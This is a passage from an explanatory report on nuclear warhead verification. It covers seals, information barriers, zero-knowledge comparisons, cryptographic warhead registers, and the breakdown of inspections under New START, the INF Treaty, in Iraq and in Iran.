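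Another argument for a mediocre seal, that the host cannot be sure of beating it, depends on each attempt carrying an independent risk of detection. If each secret attempt to open a container had a 10% chance of leaving a trace that inspectors noticed, a host that tried 20 times would have about an 88% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9^20). But a government can obtain similar seals and practise on them in a laboratory until it has a method that leaves no trace, after which 20 attempts are no riskier than one. Johnston and Warner's objection is strongest here, because the adversary is a state with time and money.

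They accept that security theater can reassure the public and give negotiators something easy to agree on while they work on better measures. It can also get inspectors inside a plant, where they may learn more from looking around and talking to staff than from the seals. They think better seals are possible if governments will pay for them and admit that the present ones are weak. Their main remedy is to have sceptics attack a device early in its design, and to keep its developers from deciding whether to use it.

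New START's examinations partly met that demand, because the people taking the detector apart worked for a rival government and had no stake in its success. But this helped most when the inspecting party did the examining, since it wanted any weakness fixed. A host that found a way to fool the inspectors' detector would have preferred to keep quiet, so the inspecting party also needed its own specialists to look for ways to fool the detector before handing one over for examination.

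## Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

Inspectors used New START's neutron detector only to confirm that an object was non-nuclear. The object passed if it gave off no more neutrons than its surroundings, and the host revealed nothing. MacArthur (2014), in *Warhead Confirmation*, a talk at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, notes that a future treaty might cover stored warheads and require inspectors to confirm that an object *is* a warhead. Otherwise, a host could dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. But a measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead also reveals information about its design.

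No treaty has required inspectors to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. New START used radiation measurements only to show that an object was not a warhead, and the INF Treaty used neutron readings to distinguish two types of missile. Methods for confirming a warhead while keeping its design secret exist only as prototypes, demonstrations and simulations.

### What the radiation gives away

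Each isotope of plutonium (a variety of the element with its own atomic weight) gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. A good detector sorts the rays by energy to measure the proportions of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Metal around the plutonium absorbs low-energy rays more than high-energy ones, so the same reading also contains clues about the surrounding layers.

Inspectors use neutrons to measure the plutonium's mass. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously far more often than plutonium-239 atoms, and each split releases several neutrons almost at once. A *neutron multiplicity counter* records how often two or three neutrons arrive together, from which an analyst can calculate the mass of plutonium-240. If that mass is 180 grams, and the gamma rays show six grams of plutonium-240 for every 100 of plutonium-239, the object also holds 3,000 grams of plutonium-239. The neutron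 pattern also depends on how often one split sets off another, which depends on the plutonium's shape and density.

An inspector who took these readings home would know a good deal about how the host builds its weapons. If she came from a state without nuclear weapons, the host might also have broken its promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help such states acquire them.

An *information barrier* keeps the readings inside the equipment and releases only an agreed answer, usually as a green or red light. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the AVNG (attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays), a design on which American, Russian and IAEA experts had provisionally agreed.

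In this design, a computer in a shielded cabinet calculates the results and compares them with agreed thresholds. The operator can only use switches to select a calibration, a background reading, a check with a small neutron source or a real measurement. The computer has no hard drive. It holds secret data in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and its program is stored on a chip that nobody can rewrite. If anyone breaks into the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power.

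The barrier must also block less obvious leaks. Tolk (2007) warns in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that a short counting time would suggest a strong source. Counting every item for the same length of time would remove that clue.

As MacArthur observes, a barrier this effective conceals the object, the measuring system and the data. Honest inspectors can't see them either, so they need some other reason to believe the lights.

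### Thresholds or a trusted reference

The AVNG carries out an *attribute test*, which checks whether an object has certain agreed properties. It tests whether the object contains plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass of plutonium is above a threshold, which the builders eventually set at 2 kg. The ratio distinguishes weapons plutonium from most plutonium made in power reactors. Weapons plutonium is at least 93% plutonium-239, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*.

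In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that once the two sides have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. With a 2 kg threshold, the host could remove 1.4 kg of plutonium from an object that held 3.5 kg, and the object would still pass. Doing this to six objects would yield 8.4 kg, enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure. A plain lump of weapons plutonium would also pass, though it is not a warhead.

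A *template test* is harder to fool. It compares a detailed radiation fingerprint of the object with that of a reference warhead, so it can distinguish one type of warhead from another and detect missing material. But someone has to establish that the reference is genuine. If the host supplied a dummy as the reference, the test would accept similar dummies and reject real warheads.

Radiation measurements cannot easily show whether the reference warhead is genuine, so inspectors would have to rely on where it came from. They might choose a missile on active duty at random, watch the host remove a warhead and use that warhead as the reference. A state is unlikely to mount many dummies on missiles it relies on for its defence. Inspectors could also take warheads from five missiles and check that they all matched. If one in five deployed warheads were dummies, the chance that all five were dummies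 would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.2^5). Seals and cameras would then have to protect the reference for as long as it was needed under the treaty, and each type of warhead would need its own reference.

Engineers have mostly preferred attribute tests, largely because these do not need a secret reference object. However, attribute tests are hard to calibrate. Langner and colleagues explain that warheads would be the best objects for testing the equipment, but inspectors cannot measure them independently without learning secrets. They have to use unclassified plutonium, which may be quite unlike what they will later measure.

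### Who has the device last

Just before the device measures a warhead, the host wants to certify it, in case someone has added a transmitter, and the inspecting party wants to authenticate it, in case someone has rigged the lights. Only one of them can go last, and that party could have altered the device while alone with it. Brotz therefore treats the last party to have sole control of a device as its supplier, even if the device came from a shop.

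The inspecting party cannot make up for this afterwards. Once the device has measured a warhead, the host will not let inspectors take the device apart, because it might still contain some of the secret information.

In practice, the host has the stronger position because the measuring device sits in its building. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) say that the host demands total confidence while the inspecting party must accept "appropriate" confidence. They think this imbalance is limited because the host will later be the inspecting party and because either side can veto the device's design. That is reasonable for two nuclear rivals, but less reassuring for an international agency, which never acts as host.

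Their solution lets both sides have a private examination, but of different copies:

1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. Inspectors choose one copy at random to use and at least one to take home. Any others stay in store under the seals of both sides.
4. Inspectors take apart the copies they brought home.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together.
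6. They use it to measure the warhead.

During the design stage, neither side may include a *black box*, a part that the other does not fully understand. This rule causes less conflict than it might, because both sides want simple circuits, few functions and complete documentation. The host cares more about what data the device retains after it is turned off, and the inspecting party cares more about seals, since it has to leave the equipment in the host's country.

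Brotz would have both sides check the work at every stage, with each product that passes becoming the reference for the next. For a circuit board, they would compare the circuit diagram with the agreed requirements, the list of connections with the diagram, the layout with the list, and the finished board with the layout. An examiner who receives only a finished board has to work back to the requirements in one step, which leaves more room for error. Brotz concedes that many of the tools for these comparisons do not exist yet.

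The two sides could also supply different parts and assemble the device jointly. The host might provide the circuit boards and the inspecting party the *firmware*, the program stored on the device's chips. The host would then need hardware that could defeat the inspecting party's program to rig the lights, and the inspecting party could leak secrets only if its program could send them out through the host's hardware. Each side would still have to examine the other's contribution, and the arrangement achieves little if either is later left alone with the assembled device.

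Joint testing is also difficult. A realistic test needs several kilograms of plutonium in a building the host controls, and inspectors can hardly put a sample in the device without the host knowing which one it is. An electronic generator that imitates the detectors' signals would avoid this problem, but it would test only the rest of the device, not the detectors.

### How many copies to dissect

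If the host alters one copy out of *n* and inspectors dissect *m* chosen at random, their chance of catching it is *m*/*n*. With ten copies and three dissections, that is 30%. They have a 10% chance of using the altered copy to measure the warhead and a 60% chance of leaving it in storage, where it might still do harm later.

A cunning host would alter more than one. If it alters *k* copies, the chance that inspectors use an altered copy without having dissected one is

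(*k*/*n*) × C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n* − 1, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The last column of the table gives this chance when the host picks the best *k* for its purposes.

| Copies dissected, out of ten | Chance of catching a single altered copy | Host's best chance of getting an altered copy into use unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% (alters five) |
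| 3 | 30% | 13% (alters two) |
| 5 | 50% | 10% (alters one) |
| 9 | 90% | 10% (alters one) |

The last column stops improving after the fifth dissection, because a single altered copy always has a one in ten chance of being the one in use. Only a larger batch would lower that chance. Further dissections still help deter cheating, because a host that alters one copy will be caught nine times out of ten if inspectors dissect nine.

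All this assumes that the inspectors would recognise an alteration and that nobody changes the chosen copy between the draw and the measurement. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010) caution that random selection does not solve the authentication problem but moves it to another place and time. Inspectors get months to work in their own laboratory, but in return they have to keep watch over a large machine deep inside another country. The method is also expensive because it means building neutron counters to destroy them. MacArthur and colleagues therefore suggest assembling counters from small modules, so that inspectors can take home a few of these instead of a whole machine.

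### The Trilateral Initiative and the AVNG

The most serious attempt to build such equipment began in 1996, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to monitor plutonium from weapons, including pieces whose shape was still secret. Over six years they held 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

American laboratories built two prototypes. They showed the first at Los Alamos in June 1999 and the second, which measured six attributes, to Russian visitors in the summer of 2000. In the second demonstration, the Americans measured a component of an American weapon, and in 2014 MacArthur still called this the only measurement of its kind. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* reports that the Russians chose a sample of plutonium oxide for the Americans to measure again. The Americans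 also showed that the system shut down if someone tried to breach the barrier.

Both prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier hid the information engineers needed to find the cause. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display that would show error codes only to the host, over a one-way link so that the host could not use it to tamper. This would help with repairs, but the inspectors would have to take the host's word for what had gone wrong.

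The experts had still not agreed on a mass threshold by 2001, and the initiative ended in 2002. The Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative* attributes the slow progress partly to obscure technical differences and partly to a separate US–Russian agreement on plutonium in 2000 that drew political attention away. The initiative left behind a model verification agreement, which Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think states could still use.

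VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, built the AVNG under a contract between American and Russian laboratories and demonstrated it to Americans over three days in June 2009. The Americans never saw the device operate in person. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) explain in *AVNG System Demonstration* that it was in a secure area while the visitors sat in a conference room with a telephone. Russian staff filmed the measurements each morning, and the Americans watched the film in the afternoon.

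To make sure the video was not an old recording, the Americans gave their hosts an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on the screen. They also telephoned at irregular times to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera.

The Russians measured three plutonium sources and an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The correct answers were as follows:

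| Source | Contains plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| Imitator | No | – | No |

The device classified them all correctly. It also shut down properly when the operators opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency button and cut the power. A fourth source, with 2 kg of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, was exactly at both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it. The demonstration therefore showed little about how the AVNG would handle a borderline object.

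Like the American prototypes, the AVNG had an open mode as well as a secure mode. In open mode, used only for unclassified objects, a monitor displayed the full readings. The control computer identified unclassified contents by grooves on the container, and on the third day the Russians filled in a groove to simulate a secret object. The computer that made the measurement received no signal about the mode or the grooves, because data could travel only from it to the control computer. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) argues that good results in open mode are therefore evidence of good results in secure mode.

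This argument has a gap, because the plutonium itself could serve as the signal. A programmer who knew the masses and ratios of the test sources could have made the device report those sources correctly and show three green lights for everything else. Inspectors would have to find that trick by examining the program or taking apart a copy of the device. The test sources also came from a Russian plant, and a Russian institute had measured them, although American experts reviewed the data and both sides checked the seals on the containers.

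Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concludes that adversaries can design such a device together but that this one took much too long. The experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls, yet staff turnover, budgets and policy caused delays. Their task was also unusually well defined, since both governments had settled on three attributes and assumed from the start that all three needed protection. Without that assumption, Luke thinks, the Americans would have been excluded from Russian discussions about what was sensitive.

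### Britain and Norway

According to NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation that took part, Britain and Norway jointly researched information barriers and managed access to sensitive sites. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain had a legal as well as a military reason to keep warhead designs from it. Britain's Ministry of Defence and its warhead laboratory also took part, along with VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation.

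The British-Norwegian information barrier used only gamma rays to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. The AVNG's test used the inverse ratio. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, a progress report, also describes six exercises with participants from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

Norwegian researchers kept studying the method for years. In *Investigating the method of UK*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) examined it as a test of two attributes, the presence of plutonium-239 and the isotope ratio. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) applied it to used reactor fuel, a demanding test because other radioactive products in the fuel can drown out the plutonium's gamma rays.

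Leaving out neutron measurements makes the device simpler and easier to examine, but then it can't establish the mass of the plutonium. Plutonium absorbs most of its own gamma rays, so a thin shell looks much like a solid ball to a gamma-ray detector outside it. A host could therefore pass the ratio test with far less plutonium than a warhead contains.

### Comparing warheads with preloaded detectors

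An information barrier collects the secret and then hides it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a measurement that never collected the secret, so they borrowed the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic procedure for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They explain it with marbles. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each hold the same number. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what it was because he doesn't know how many marbles were already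 in the buckets. If Alice had put unequal numbers in one pair, Bob would have had only a one in ten chance of missing it.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), the host places a reference warhead and a test warhead in front of a neutron beam, with an array of detectors behind each. On their own, the detectors would record a picture of the warhead's inside, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly loads counts into the detectors beforehand as a "negative" of that picture. The preloaded and measured counts should then add up to the same total in every detector.

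Glaser (2015) gives 5,000 as the maximum count in the simulations. The following example illustrates the method using that total and invented readings for three detectors. The dummy has too little plutonium in front of detector B, so more neutrons get through.

| Detector | Count from a real warhead | Preload | Total for a real warhead | Count from a dummy | Total for a dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
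| A | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| B | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,600 | 5,600 |
| C | 3,400 | 1,600 | 5,000 | 3,400 | 5,000 |

Inspectors see only the totals. A total of 5,000 varies randomly by about √5,000, or 71. An excess of 600 is more than eight times that, so it cannot plausibly be due to chance.

The preloads have to vary randomly too. If the host always put exactly 3,800 into detector A, only the 1,200 measured neutrons would fluctuate, by about √1,200, or 35. After many readings, inspectors could calculate the secret count from the size of the fluctuation. The host can prevent this by using preloads that fluctuate like a real count averaging 3,800, because every total then varies by about √5,000, or 71, whatever the secret count is.

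A dishonest host could make a negative of the dummy, with 2,400 preloaded at detector B, and hope that the inspectors put it behind the dummy. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which array goes with which object. If the dummy's negative ends up behind the reference, detector B reads 4,400 there and 5,600 behind the dummy, and the inspectors catch the host. The chance of catching it is 50% in one round and 97% after five, with fresh arrays each time (1 − 0.5^5). The failed comparison would also reveal how the two objects differ, so cheating puts the host's own secrets at risk.

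In the original simulations by Glaser and colleagues, which used a slightly different system of preloads, the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium, the replacement of plutonium with lead, and the replacement of plutonium metal with plutonium oxide. The method is harder to carry out with real equipment. The team planned to use bubble detectors, in which each neutron that registers leaves a visible bubble in a gel, so the count needs no electronics that anyone could rig. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* reported concerns about whether the neutron source would be steady enough and whether an inspector could tell a fresh bubble from a preloaded one.

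Both could expose the secret. An inspector who could recognise fresh bubbles would count them. If the source ran 5% too strong, the totals in the table for a real warhead would become 5,060, 5,100 and 5,170. The differences between those totals would faintly reproduce the hidden picture, even though the host had done nothing wrong.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) moved the idea from simulation to a laboratory experiment, using bubble detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. A separate group led by Areg Danagoulian has tested other physical comparisons. According to I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*, the group found it easier to detect a fake with the wrong isotopes than one with the right materials in the wrong arrangement. Karl van Bibber, a nuclear engineer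 at Berkeley, called the work promising but said there was "yet a ways to go".

None of these experiments removes the need for a reference warhead known to be genuine, because a zero-knowledge comparison can show only that two objects match, and two identical dummies would also match.

### Hashes and a register of warheads

Even a perfect warhead detector would not show where the rest of the arsenal is. To learn that, the two governments would need to exchange records, but neither wants the other to know the location of every warhead. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a register that lets each side commit to its records now and reveal parts of them later.

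The register depends on cryptographic hashes, the short file fingerprints that the IAEA's cameras already use when they sign pictures. Nobody can feasibly find two different records with the same hash, so a host that has handed over a hash cannot later swap the record behind it. It is also infeasible to reconstruct an unknown record from its hash.

The second property fails when a record has few possible contents. If it could contain only one of 50 known bases, for example, a rival could hash all 50 names and see which result matched. The host therefore adds a long random number to each item before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until it wants to reveal the item.

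Washington and Moscow each suspect that the other's standard hash function might contain a hidden weakness. Perry uses both, placing the result of the American SHA-256 next to that of the Russian GOST R 34.11-94. To substitute a false record, a cheat would have to find one that produced the same results as the original under both functions, so neither government needs to trust the other's standard to detect a substitution. The combination does less for secrecy, because if one function leaked part of its input, adding the other's result would not stop the leak.

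Every warhead would have a "passport" that gained an entry whenever someone moved, repaired or dismantled it. Each entry would list the time, place, operation, staff and certain components, along with the hash of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry would break the chain. The host would hash each item separately, combine the results into one hash and send that to the other side. At agreed intervals, the other side could ask to see particular items. The host might then reveal that an entry concerned maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas while keeping the rest secret.

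The host also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the new entry obeys the treaty, for example that a journey took no longer than the rules permit. If a blizzard delays a train beyond that limit, the host can't produce the proof. It must then declare an exception and explain it, and the other government can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission.

In Perry's tests, producing a proof took about 37 minutes on one rented server, while checking it took less than a fortieth of a second. At 10,000 entries a day, the load Perry uses to estimate storage, the two sides together would need about 260 such servers running constantly, a trivial expense compared with that of a nuclear arsenal. Much of the proving time comes from the two national hash functions, which are inefficient to compute inside this kind of proof. A newer function would be far faster, but both governments would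 have to trust it.

The proof system also has a political complication, because whoever sets it up could cheat. It relies on public numbers generated at the start from secret values, and anyone who kept those values could forge proofs. Both governments would need to take part in generating the numbers, so that neither ever held all the secret values.

A team that included both authors showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023, but no treaty has used the system. A valid proof shows that an entry follows the rules, but the entry could still be false. A host could also omit fifty warheads from the register, and every proof about the others would still be valid.

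Perry replies that both countries already keep warhead databases for their own use and have strong reasons to keep them accurate, since a misplaced warhead could be stolen. Maintaining a false second database would be laborious, and satellites might expose the discrepancies. This is a good argument that neither country would falsify thousands of entries about warheads in regular use. It is much weaker for a few warheads stored untouched in a bunker, which generate almost no entries. Inspectors would still have to visit storage sites and compare what they found with the register.

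## When a host stops the inspections

A detector that both sides trust is useless if the host will not let the inspectors in. Hosts have shut inspectors out several times, and their stated reasons had more to do with wars and sanctions than with the inspections themselves.

### New START, 2020 to 2026

For nine years, the United States and Russia seem to have used almost every inspection New START allowed them. Each carried out all 18 permitted inspections in 2011, according to the American government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Their combined total reached 252 by February 2018 (Arms Control Association) and 328 by about 2020 (Federation of American Scientists, *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*). Neither side inspected on site after March 2020, so 328 should be the final figure. The treaty would have allowed 540 over its 15 years.

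The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. From mid-2021 they discussed a restart but did not settle the terms. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia responded by exempting all its sites. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) relied on a clause that lets a party exempt facilities temporarily "in exceptional cases". Russia said that a restart would give the Americans "unilateral advantages" because flight restrictions made it hard for Russian inspectors to reach the United States.

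The United States replied that Russia had not cited any specific condition at any specific facility. The American reading of the clause is more natural, because an indefinite exemption for every site is hard to distinguish from a refusal. But Russia's complaint about reciprocity had some basis, since each side had accepted inspectors only in return for sending its own.

The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) was due to discuss the dispute in Cairo on 29 November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting just before it began. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, later said that the two sides could not discuss strategic stability while ignoring events in Ukraine. On 31 January 2023 the United States found Russia in non-compliance for refusing inspections and for failing to hold the meeting within the required 45 days. An American official called both violations "easily remedied", according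 to the Arms Control Association.

Three weeks later, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). His conditions for resuming were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms talks (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). Russia also had an older grievance about bombers and submarine launchers that the United States had converted and stopped counting. By Russia's count, which Sputnik repeats, these put the United States 101 over the limit.

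Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits but stopped sending data on 28 February 2023. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then stopped sending its own data in March and its notifications in June. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) described these steps as lawful countermeasures.

In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit in 2024 but said Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Without declarations from each base, American analysts had no baseline. They also no longer received notice when a missile went into storage or a submarine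 into long repairs, which would have shown that its warheads no longer counted toward the limit.

The State Department conceded that inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty. Ten inspections a year are less likely to find a small excess than a large one.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if Washington did the same. Donald Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he said "if it expires, it expires", according to an NTI fact sheet. The treaty lapsed on 5 February. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said an extension would not have benefited the United States, because the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range weapons (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)).

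When asked whether the United States and Russia had agreed to keep to the old terms in the meantime, the White House spokeswoman answered "Not to my knowledge" (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026). Russian officials have since said they will respect the limits for as long as the Americans do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Neither side can send inspectors to check whether the other is complying. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but they set no date and made no arms control commitments (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

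### A banned missile and no right to inspect it

INF inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, after the 13 years the treaty provided for. The ban on the missiles had no end date. An American official told the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that the parties went on exchanging notifications. The negotiators presumably reasoned that there would be nothing left to inspect once both sides had destroyed their missiles and closed the production lines.

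In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for testing a missile meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a truck. Neither test looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a truck-mounted missile that could fly a banned distance. Russia denied this and put the maximum range at 480 kilometres.

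On 23 January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow. The United States and its main allies did not attend. American officials objected that Russia controlled the display and that a static display could not show how far the missile flies. They wanted Russia to destroy the missiles and launchers.

The objection was sound, because estimating the missile's range requires knowing its fuel capacity, fuel consumption and weight. An inspector would have had to open the missile, and even then she could not have established where earlier test missiles had flown. The simple measurements that had distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25 would not have settled this dispute. Still, Washington might have countered by proposing the inspection it did want, if only to see whether Russia would refuse.

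Russia in turn claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, and it had no right to inspect those either. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and the treaty ended on 2 August. In October 2020 Putin proposed that each side inspect the other's disputed equipment, but no inspections followed. The two governments might have found such an exchange easier to arrange while they still had a treaty, inspection teams and agreed rules for escorts.

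### Iraq and the Americans on the UN teams

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to see that it did. Iraq accepted the terms because it had lost the war. Governments, especially that of the United States, lent UNSCOM many of its experts.

On 29 October 1997 Iraq gave the Americans on the inspection teams a week to leave, claiming that the United States was using the inspections to spy and to prolong sanctions. It expelled them on 13 November. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM, withdrew nearly all the other inspectors too, because he would not let Iraq choose their nationalities. Russia then brokered a compromise, and within about a week the teams were back with their Americans. When Iran removed some of the IAEA's best inspectors in 2023, the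 agency carried on with the rest. Butler's approach denies the host any benefit from refusing only some inspectors, but it works only if the host suffers when they all leave. Iraq stood to lose because it wanted UNSCOM to certify that it had disarmed, so that the Security Council would lift the sanctions.

In January 1998 Iraq accused Ritter, the former Marine who had been among the first Americans at Votkinsk, of being a spy and blocked the team he led. Iraq ended its cooperation in stages that August and October. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and none returned to search for these weapons until November 2002.

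Evidence for part of Iraq's accusation emerged within weeks. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams. In March the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM, using the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. Certification is supposed to prevent this kind of abuse, but Iraq had no right to take the equipment apart before the inspectors installed it.

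Iraq had concealed weapons programmes from UNSCOM for years, so the spying did not justify Iraq's obstruction. But it made Iraq's accusation believable to governments that might otherwise have dismissed it. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments.

For almost four years, outsiders had to guess what Iraq was doing. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the March 2003 invasion, an American-led search team found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

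### Iran since 2021

Iran reduced access step by step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal, arguing that the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In June 2022 it took down 27 IAEA cameras after the agency's Board criticised it over uranium traces at undeclared sites. About 40 others, which Iran's basic safeguards agreement required, kept running.

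Some of the lost cameras had monitored workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Without them the agency lost what it calls *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of what exists and where it has gone. Later visits do not fill a gap in that record. Suppose a workshop can make ten centrifuges a month and the cameras are off for a year. Inspectors who return and find 100 new machines cannot tell whether the workshop made only those or made another 20 that are hidden in a tunnel. They would have to rely on the workshop's records, which the host kept.

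The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began the bombing that led the agency to withdraw its inspectors. In September the agency and Iran agreed on practical arrangements for inspectors to return, and by November they were back at several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. Since a new war began on 28 February 2026, inspectors have had access only to the Bushehr power plant, which they visited in September (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

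The largest unknown is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. By the agency's measure, this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Even if that is correct, the location of up to 240 kg, enough for more than five bombs, is unclear. Some of it may be under rubble. Since about 44 kg is enough for one bomb, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the stock to rule out a diversion of that size.

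Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

Iran's representative in Vienna, Reza Najafi, has argued that wartime conditions prevent Iran from safely and securely preparing information about the bombed plants (NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*). In November 2026 Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, went further, saying inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's other conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (*غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

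Parts of this are reasonable, since a bombed enrichment plant is dangerous and a government under attack has reason to fear that a precise account of its surviving uranium will reach its attackers. The argument is weaker for undamaged plants. Grossi told the Security Council in late October that Iran had also withheld information about those plants and access to them, except at Bushehr (Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*).

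The agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out diversion of Iran's declared material. It did not find that Iran had diverted any. The agency would report the same thing whether a state had hidden its uranium or had only refused to let inspectors in.

### Commissions, the Board and the Security Council

Each missile treaty had a joint commission for disputes. INF had the Special Verification Commission, START I had the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). Officials from the two sides met in private and made decisions only when both agreed.

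This suited practical problems in which both governments wanted the inspections to continue. Experts had settled the CargoScan quarrel at Votkinsk in much the same way. But the commissions had no judge, no casting vote and no penalties. The INF commission met over the 9M729 in 2016 and 2017 without result. When the United States proposed an emergency session of the BCC in March 2023, Russia promptly declined, and the treaty provided for no further step.

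If the commission couldn't settle a dispute, a government could stop fulfilling its own obligations, as Washington did when it withheld data, or leave the treaty. New START would have ended three months after a notice of withdrawal, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement*. Either response punishes the offender by giving it less information, but withdrawal also frees the offender from the treaty's limits. This weakness was probably unavoidable, because neither government would have let an outsider overrule it on its nuclear forces.

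The IAEA's Board can act against the wishes of the state concerned, because it decides by vote. It can find a state in non-compliance, as it has twice with Iran, and report it to the Security Council, which, unlike the Board, can order sanctions or authorise force.

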